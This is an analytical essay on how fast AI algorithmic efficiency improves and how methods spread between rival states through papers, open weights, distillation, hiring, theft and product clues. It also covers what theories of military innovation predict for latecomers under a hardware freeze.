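Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They estimate how much compute went into each model, look up its test scores and release date, and credit better methods with any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the output growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

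One approach is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. If we leave out the size of the model and the part of the loss that no method can remove, their equation becomes:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − γ × year

Here β measures how much the loss falls when a developer uses more training data, and γ measures how much it falls each year with the same data. The ratio γ/β is the yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency. The full equation treats model size in the same way. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The 90% interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold down to 1.5-fold.

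The other approach is to pick a score and track the least compute that anyone has used to reach it. The slope of a line through the record lows, plotted over time, gives the rate. This needs fewer assumptions, but the rate depends heavily on the score chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, a reduction of about 3-fold a year. The compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year.

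### Estimates for language models

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data end in 2023. Later work uses tests of what finished models can do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

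where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within a generation the models differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give 5-fold and 4-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold.

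When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold a year. The most efficient developers were therefore improving faster than those at the frontier, although the ranges overlap.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Within two families of models, they found that task length rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so a 3.3-fold increase requires about 14 times the effective compute. Physical compute grew about 4-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 3.5 for algorithms. This method has the advantage of measuring practical work and including the later stages of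 training.

Tadepalli (2026) made the newest estimate for a different purpose, which was to work out how fast a fixed stock of chips could support more AI workers. That depends on the cost of running models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he gave half the weight to a figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what companies charge to run open-weight models. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the study found that algorithms reduced the cost of a given benchmark score about threefold a year. He divided the other half among three estimates based on training. One of these, which counts only innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale, is just 9% a year.

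| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
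| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 | 2–50 |

Ho's guess is higher than the rest partly because the other training estimates don't fully capture post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. He had earlier estimated that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. He wrote that his guess might change from one day to the next.

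### Why catching up is faster than leading

Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up progress. Measuring how much improved methods contributed to this year's best model requires knowing how last year's methods would have performed in a training run of the same size, and usually no one has tried that. Catch-up progress is visible in past results, when one developer reaches a score and another later reaches it with less compute.

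Catch-up progress is likely to be faster. The first developer to reach a capability doesn't know how little compute would have been enough. Followers can copy some of its methods and train on its model's answers, a technique called distillation. In an early demonstration that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders advance. A rival might match the best model with less compute by training on its answers, but the leader has no better model to learn from. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho describes three ways a developer with little compute can become more efficient. Only inventing better methods first can take it past the leader, while copying methods and distilling models mainly help it keep up. He guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed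 several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The student model also has to be large enough. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

The results of Mertens and colleagues, converted to yearly rates, show the difference within a single study. Shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 a year. The least compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell about 5-fold a year among major developers, and about 36-fold when small developers were included. The 36-fold figure compares extremes, so an unusual model or a bad estimate of compute could account for much of it.

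### Scher's estimate of 60-fold a year

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most detailed estimate of catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. He had previously believed the rate was about 3× a year.

Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database. He set a threshold every five points on the index. For each threshold, he found the models from March 2023 to September 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. Twelve thresholds had enough models to give a slope.

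The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher averaged their logarithms, giving more weight to thresholds he trusted more and none to the highest few. He got 57-fold a year, which he rounded to 60. The median was 16-fold. Much of the difference comes from one threshold, a score of 45, where the slope is 30,000-fold. Without it, the weighted average falls to about 25-fold.

That threshold also shows how the method can go wrong. The first model to pass it, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell in the same bracket and had probably used far less, but methods hadn't improved that much in a week. Grok 3 isn't the only problem, because the slope without it is still very steep, at more than 3,000-fold a year.

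As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the same tests after about 7.8 × 10^23, an eleventh as many. At that rate, the training computation needed would fall nearly 50-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as much text on those tests, so some of the computation saved in training was used to run the model instead.

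Taking other evidence into account, Scher forecast catch-up progress of about 20-fold over the following year, rather than 60-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, thought the analysis was unreliable. He initially argued that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the numbers without them, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah therefore withdrew the claim, though he still thought this was a large change from removing two models.

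His other objections are stronger. Shah thought it a bad sign that the slopes varied so widely and depended on choices that shouldn't matter much. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, one slope came out at more than 10^16-fold a year. Ho explains how such numbers arise with the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would be 244 million-fold a year. Shah also argued that developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that reasoning models seem to need less compute than they do because the calculation ignores what they use when answering. All of these make catch-up progress look faster than it is.

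Scher and Shah made similar forecasts, though they disagreed about the method. Both estimated how much compute it would take in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from a year earlier. Scher's central guess was a twentieth as much compute as the original, and Shah's was about a thirteenth. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, but warned that his own forecast would overstate real progress, for the reasons he had already given. The compute needed for a given benchmark score therefore seems to have been falling 10-fold to 20-fold a year, with somewhat slower progress in useful ability.

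### Why the estimates could be wrong

Better-run companies may also choose different amounts of compute, which can distort any estimate of algorithmic progress based on past models. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines this problem in a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

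If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the fitted equation will attribute some of the benefit of their methods to the data. This makes β too high, and so makes the estimated rate of progress, γ/β, too low. If companies with better methods use less data, because they can win without it, the estimate will be too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

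Whitfill also found a hint that the bias inflates the 2024 study's estimate of progress. Experiments that keep methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the study estimated about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the study would overstate the yearly growth rate about ninefold, and its 2.8-fold a year would shrink to 12% a year. He calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho nevertheless called the criticism of his own paper potentially devastating. *A Rosetta Stone* avoids part of the problem by estimating k within families of models, but it has very few families.

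Studies that cover only pre-training underestimate algorithmic progress because they miss the gains from reasoning. Testing finished models but counting only pre-training compute makes recent models look too efficient, because it includes those gains but leaves out the compute used for post-training. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in his data, but not for Grok 4. Companies publish too little for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

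Another difficulty is that much of the gain may come from data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the Transformer and the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size and data. He thinks better training text, paid work by human experts and distillation account for much of the remaining gain.

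Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but he supports his view with an example. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. A recent program called nanochat produces an equally good model for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but without the hardware, the other factors together give an improvement of only about 1.9-fold a year.

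He also suspects that some of Amodei's fourfold a year is double counting. If a company buys more chips, the connections between them may become a bottleneck, and the share of their capacity it uses may fall from 60% to 40%. When its engineers get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, although it has only recovered what it lost by expanding. Under a freeze, no one would be adding chips, so there would be fewer such losses to recover.

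Hans Gundlach, who led the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, is less sure that data matters so much. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more cheaply by using more text of the same quality and repeating it less. Whether gains come from data or know-how matters to a rival state, because know-how leaks more easily than a dataset.

### What the two rates mean for parity

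If catch-up progress is faster than frontier progress, a follower soon gains each of the leader's old capabilities but always remains behind. Suppose a treaty freezes the larger state's hardware advantage at 9 to 1. The larger state's methods become three times as efficient each year, and the compute needed to match any existing model falls 16-fold a year. The smaller state can then match each of its rival's models after nine and a half months, compared with two years if it relied on threefold progress alone. But the larger state becomes 2.4 times as efficient in those nine and a half months, so it always has a better model, and the gap in effective compute stays at 2.4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

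This is probably too favourable to the smaller state. Catch-up rates track the most efficient developer in the world, which may be an American company making a cheap version of its own model. They also depend on access to the leader's models, and a government could keep its best ones secret. Some of the fastest catch-up on record began with a wasteful model such as Grok 3. A leader that couldn't buy more chips would have more reason to be efficient the first time, leaving followers less waste to remove.

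The faster rate is the right one for judging how long a dangerous capability stays out of other people's reach. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in just over two years. At 60-fold, that drop would take less than seven months. The two superpowers could be at parity while many smaller actors gained the capabilities both had a year or two earlier.

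### No one has measured a freeze

These estimates all come from years when hardware was growing quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Some of the measured progress came from using scale-dependent innovations in ever larger training runs, and a freeze would reduce that part.

Researchers usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the risk with a deliberately extreme alternative, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 200 adds nothing. As long as T kept growing, both formulas could fit the same history, and the difference would appear only after the freeze.

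Existing studies support very different forecasts for a freeze. Under the assumptions of *A Rosetta Stone*, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the frontier's recent pace of 0.55. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's main model, algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows, so progress would slow towards zero if that compute stopped growing. They also give a version in which researchers contribute. With their figures for OpenAI, including staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, this version implies that efficiency would eventually rise about 1.35-fold a year.

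The closest thing to a measurement at constant scale comes from a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, participants have tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s, and they document every record. Gundlach calculates that efficiency at this scale has improved about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2, or 2.2-fold if better data counts. (His group's earlier experiments also give about 1.6-fold a year for small runs, if their 155-fold gain covers 2012 to 2023 and not the eight years that Forethought assumed.)

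For pre-training under a strict cap on the size of runs, 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold seems a better starting point than Ho's 10-fold. That range could be too high, because participants in the competition borrow ideas from companies whose compute is growing, and some of their tricks work only on small models. It could also be too low, because the competition leaves out reasoning and other post-training, where progress may be faster. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. That year wasn't a freeze either, because the compute available for experiments was still growing.

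Progress may also have sped up since most of these studies ended, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner believe, but public records don't clearly show it. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the AI evaluator METR examined the history of the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar image-recognition contest, both of which include contributions from AI. As of August, neither showed a clear change in pace, which METR found puzzling given how well AI had done on individual optimisation problems. Both contests use small models, so their results could easily miss an acceleration inside the leading companies.

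## How algorithmic ideas cross between rival states

One side's lead in methods lasts only until the other side has them too, however fast algorithms improve. American and Chinese developers learn from each other by reading papers, downloading models, querying each other's products, hiring people and stealing files. What they gain depends heavily on the channel. Developers who read a good paper learn an idea that may lead to others, while those who steal a finished model get all its capabilities but may not know how to build a better one.

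The table gives rough estimates of the delay between one side having something and the other using it. Most are based on a single case, and some are guesses.

| Channel | What crosses | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | An idea, sometimes a full recipe | 3 to 14 months |
| Open-weight models | The finished model and its design | Days |
| Distillation | Training data | About 2 months |
| People | Ideas and practical skill | Perhaps a few months |
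| Stolen documents | Recipes and engineering detail | Unknown |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | Days |
| Clues in a product | Knowledge that something works | About 4 months |

When an idea can reach a rival by several routes, the fastest one determines the lag. Suppose a rival could learn a new method in three months from a former employee or in six from clues in the finished product. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a three-month lead is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much compute. Keeping the employee quiet would raise that only to 1.7 times, because the rival would still learn the method from the product at six months.

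### Papers and code

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, discussed these leaks in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024. The leading American companies had largely stopped publishing their designs by then, but DeepSeek kept publishing, so some of the most useful papers since then have carried ideas from China to the United States.

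One of them introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes reinforcement learning cheaper. To judge whether the score for an answer was good, developers had usually trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. DeepSeek's researchers dropped the second model. They had the first one answer each question several times and compared each score with the average for the group:

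advantage of an answer = (its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the right one. A programmer who has read the formula can implement it in a few lines of code.

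DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024 and used it for R1 in January 2025. Nvidia then used it to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model released in April. The method had been public for 14 months by then, but less than three months had passed since R1 showed how well it could work. Other American companies may have used it sooner without saying so. Still, finding out which of thousands of papers matter takes much longer than the day it takes to read one, and a rival's success shortens that search.

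A company can close this channel by publishing nothing. Heim thought American companies had the worst of both worlds, because their secrecy kept ideas from other American researchers while hackers could still steal them.

### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, its rivals can start using the model the same day and can study its design, though they usually don't get the training data or learn which experiments failed.

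Nvidia's model shows how much a developer can build from such releases. Its researchers started with a compressed version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and trained it on answers from R1, which DeepSeek's licence allowed. They then trained it further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The result scored 76% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. The researchers wrote in their technical report that training on R1's answers could bring their model close to R1's performance, but that they needed reinforcement learning to surpass it.

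DeepSeek had done much the same in the other direction three months earlier, when it trained two of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Hsiao (2026) reported in July, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models even as American companies accused Chinese ones of copying.

China could narrow this channel by closing its models. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* describes Chinese companies as starting to keep their best models proprietary, but according to Epoch AI, nearly all the leading Chinese models are still open-weight. A developer also can't recall a model that others have already downloaded.

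### Distillation

Distillation requires only access to a rival's product, which the rival may be selling to millions of people. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case from November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its preview of o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

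Companies have collected far more, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its later total of 44.8 million includes a fourth company. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting exchanges, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

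A developer can train a model to imitate the answers in these exchanges. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which provides scores for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

These quantities are small compared with the data used to train a whole model. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 26 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 570 times as many. A developer that distils on this scale still has to train its model mostly on other text, using its own chips. But a small amount of well-chosen data can add a particular skill, as the university researchers were trying to do with their 10,750 examples. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April memo reported by ASIS International that distilled products could appear to match the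 originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This suggests that some of the copied ability is narrower than it looks.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic has a commercial interest, and its count of DeepSeek's exchanges seems too low to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though DeepSeek may have collected more elsewhere. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a February memo to a House committee of using new and disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences.

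Companies have tried to restrict access to their models. Chhabra (2025) told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world in September 2025. Five months later, Anthropic described how Chinese developers gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The company now looks for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, shares its findings with other companies, and is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training. These measures probably make distillation slower and more expensive, but only withdrawing a model from public sale would come close to stopping it.

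The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation should stop. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the data collection for it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no specific commitments. Beijing also encourages Chinese companies to use distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories.

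### People who change jobs

A person can pass on practical skill as well as ideas. In the ChinaTalk interview, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, wondered whether an algorithmic improvement is like a recipe anyone can follow or depends on skills learned only by doing the work. Heim compared it with chipmaking. Thieves have taken designs from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but newcomers still need experienced technicians to show them how to use the equipment. He thought this hands-on teaching might matter less in AI because the field is so young. If he is right, a rival can do a lot with a good description of an improvement and has less need to hire the person who wrote it.

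Algorithmic ideas can spread without anyone changing jobs. Heim said that someone who went to the right parties in San Francisco could learn methods that made training far more efficient.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers in 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, so most of the team learned the work at home. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Some of them must have brought back useful skills, but a year at an American university is not equivalent to a year working at OpenAI. Movement also helps the United States. Chhabra told the Senate that the country benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals.

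No one has measured how long a method takes to spread when a researcher takes it to a new employer. Nvidia released a model within three months of R1, working from a published recipe. A researcher who had already used a secret recipe could probably help a new employer reproduce it at least as quickly, provided the employer had enough chips and suitable software.

Governments can slow this channel by restricting movement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. American companies could require security clearances, but Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, objected that this would make it harder to recruit talent from abroad. He also argued that researchers in separate compartments learn less from each other's experiments. In response, Heim proposed strengthening the barriers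 around each company while leaving people inside free to talk.

### Theft

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for a Chinese venture is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying them, while still working at Google.

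The files were mostly about Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A rival would not have learned from them how to design a better model, but they could still be valuable under a hardware freeze, because better software lets a state get more work from the chips it is allowed to keep.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is worrying for security, since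 a disorganised amateur kept copying files for almost a year, but it isn't good evidence of Chinese state espionage.

Ding's penalty was also small, and he is appealing. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. By comparison, Amodei has valued some secrets at $100 million. In October the State Department also sanctioned Ding's business network, which included five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

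Secrets can also leak to states outside a treaty. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room to capture discussions of the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Prosecutors now allege that he had ties to the Saudi government, uploaded company files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). A third country that obtained a method this way could sell or trade it to either superpower.

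Stealing a finished model would save a rival far more compute than stealing documents. Heim pointed out that even a very large training run produces a file of gigabytes or terabytes. In a 2024 report on securing such files, RAND researchers identified 38 kinds of attack and described five levels of security, the highest of which would be needed against the most capable states. According to Heim, some of the measures don't reduce efficiency. Parrack thinks the leading labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so.

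How long a method stays secret depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. If 500 people know it, it will almost certainly leak within a year, and the average wait is about two and a half months. If 50 people know it, the chance of a leak within a year falls to about 40%, and the average wait rises to two years. If efficiency triples each year, a two-year lead is equivalent to having 9 times the compute, while a lead of two and a half months is equivalent to about 1.2 times. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on his estimate that only dozens of people need to know the details of a breakthrough. But the two-year lead would last only if the rival didn't discover the method independently or work it out from the product.

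### Clues in a finished product

A product can show rivals that an approach works even if its developer explains nothing. When OpenAI released o1, anyone could see that it spent longer on a question than earlier models and did better on hard problems. In an interview, Heim said he expected academics and DeepSeek to find new methods of this kind over the following year, and DeepSeek released R1 within weeks.

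DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 came out, and that gap is the usual evidence for how quickly a capable rival can work from such clues. But DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1, so it already had an important part of the method. It may also have had help from American models. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood attributed R1 to distillation and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. A rival that started with neither advantage might have needed much longer.

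Developers can give rivals less to learn from by hiding a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave o1's users only a summary of it, and other companies have done the same with later models. This removes the most useful clues, but rivals try to recover them. Anthropic found that Moonshot, later in its campaign, was trying to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning from its answers.

### Results without the means to improve them

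Distillation and stolen weights transfer a model's capabilities but not the methods used to train it, which spread through papers and people. Suppose two states have 100 units of compute each, and the leader's methods are four times as efficient as its rival's. The leader's best model then has 400 units of effective compute behind it, and the rival's has 100. The rival steals the leader's model and draws level at once. Over the next year, both states make their own methods three times as efficient, so the leader can train a model with 1,200 units of effective compute and the rival can train one with only 300. The rival's best model is still the stolen one, which is now behind by a factor of three. If the rival had stolen the leader's methods instead, it could have trained its own 400-unit model and reached 1,200 a year later.

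The researchers in Shanghai saw the same danger in their own work, and cautioned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A rival that keeps copying can stay close for a long time, but it loses its supply of better answers to train on if the leader stops selling its best models.

The distinction is weaker because a stolen model can also help a rival develop its next one. The rival can train the new model on the stolen model's outputs, study the weights to learn how the developer designed it, and use the stolen model for research. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own AI development. As models get better at research, stealing the weights would give a thief more of the leader's ability to advance.

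Knowing a rival's methods isn't always enough to keep up, because finding the next improvement takes experiments, which require compute. If compute were frozen at nine to one in the Americans' favor, a smaller state that knew every American method would still be able to run far fewer experiments than the Americans.

For some purposes, only the finished capability matters. For example, a state that wants to break into a particular network this month can do it with a stolen model, without understanding how it was trained.

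### What a cap would do to each channel

With hardware frozen, both governments would have a stronger reason to keep methods secret. They could close two channels almost at once by ordering companies to stop publishing papers and releasing weights. For now, American developers would probably lose more from this than Chinese ones, since the leading American companies already release little and their Chinese rivals release a lot.

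Distillation would be harder to stop, because companies make their money by selling the answers that rivals copy. The smaller state would also want it more, because it would benefit from a model trained on another state's share of the capped hardware, and inspectors who count chips would see nothing unusual. A government could respond by keeping its best models for its own use, which would end distillation from those models and hide any clues in their behaviour. Theft would then be the main way to copy them, and both states' intelligence services would put more effort into it. Both states would probably also restrict where their researchers could travel and work. Parrack hopes that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security first.

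Inspections would reveal some of a state's methods to its rival, and how much they revealed would depend on the cap. To check a limit on national stocks, inspectors mainly need to count chips, which reveals little about methods. To check a per-run ceiling, they need to know how many chips worked on a job and for how long. If they report that a state trained its newest model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the model matches one that took its rival 10^26, the rival learns that a method four times as efficient exists, much as DeepSeek learned from o1 that long reasoning worked, and can start looking for it. If inspectors also measured the traffic between chips, they might learn how the developer had divided the model among them, which would reveal something about the model's design.

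A cap on research compute would expose more about a state's algorithms than other compute caps would. Inspectors could hardly tell experiments from ordinary service to customers without seeing some of the code. The state with the better methods would lose more from this access, so it would have a reason to insist on a simple count of chips. That would leave its rival unsure how far behind it was.

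## What theories of military innovation predict for latecomers

Scholars disagree about how easily a latecomer can copy a rival's weapons. They base their theories mostly on ships, aircraft and factories, where copying usually took years. Whether to expect similar delays for algorithms depends on what caused those delays and whether the same causes exist in AI.

### Why latecomers might catch up

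Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes rival states alike. No higher authority protects states from their neighbours, so a state that ignores a successful weapon or practice puts itself at risk. States therefore imitate the most capable states. In the mid-19th century, for example, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly. Other armies then reorganised to do the same.

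For AI, this predicts that a state with worse methods will try hard to copy better ones, but not whether it will succeed or how long that will take. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, add that if copying were easy, states would have little reason to innovate, since they could wait and copy others. This argument is weaker for AI, because a lead of a few months may justify innovating even if the rival is certain to catch up.

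In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialised late might move fast because they could skip older techniques and build with the newest. German blast furnaces soon became better than English ones, and by the early 20th century those in southern Russia, which was poorer still, were overtaking Germany's. Building so much at once took a lot of capital, which large banks raised in Germany and the state raised in Russia.

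A latecomer in AI can likewise start with the current Transformer without paying to develop its predecessors. Gerschenkron's latecomers also benefited because incumbents, such as English ironmasters with working furnaces, had a reason to keep using old equipment. A latecomer in AI lacks this second advantage, because an American AI company can use a better training method in its next run at little cost. For algorithms, his argument therefore supports catching up more than overtaking.

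### Money and organisation

The adoption-capacity theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) holds that how quickly and widely an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much the adopter has to reorganise. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology has commercial uses. The amount of reorganisation depends on whether the innovation changes what a military sees as its main task, or threatens the status of its leading members, such as an air force's fighter pilots.

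| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly, so the first adopter gains little | Newer organisations adopt it and older ones often don't (suicide bombing) |
| **High cost** | Spreads among rich states and widens their lead over others (nuclear weapons) | Few states adopt it, and the first can stay ahead for decades (carrier warfare) |

The aircraft carrier shows how an inventor can lose its advantage. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. It led the world in using battleships, so it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare.

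The Soviet Union then spent decades trying to copy carrier warfare and failed. According to a summary of the book in Al Jundi, an Emirati military magazine, the Soviets had the money and the naval experts but not an organisation that could handle the very difficult work of launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet. Most other countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

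In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI. He expected expensive computing to slow the spread of advanced systems, but he expected finished algorithms to spread more easily because they are software and take far less computing power to run than to train. He also expected commercial AI to spread faster than AI from military research. Commercial demand had spread railways around the world, while stealth technology, which has no civilian use, stayed with very few states. He couldn't tell in 2018 which kind of research would matter more. Companies have led the field since then, which should help ideas spread, but the cost of training has risen greatly.

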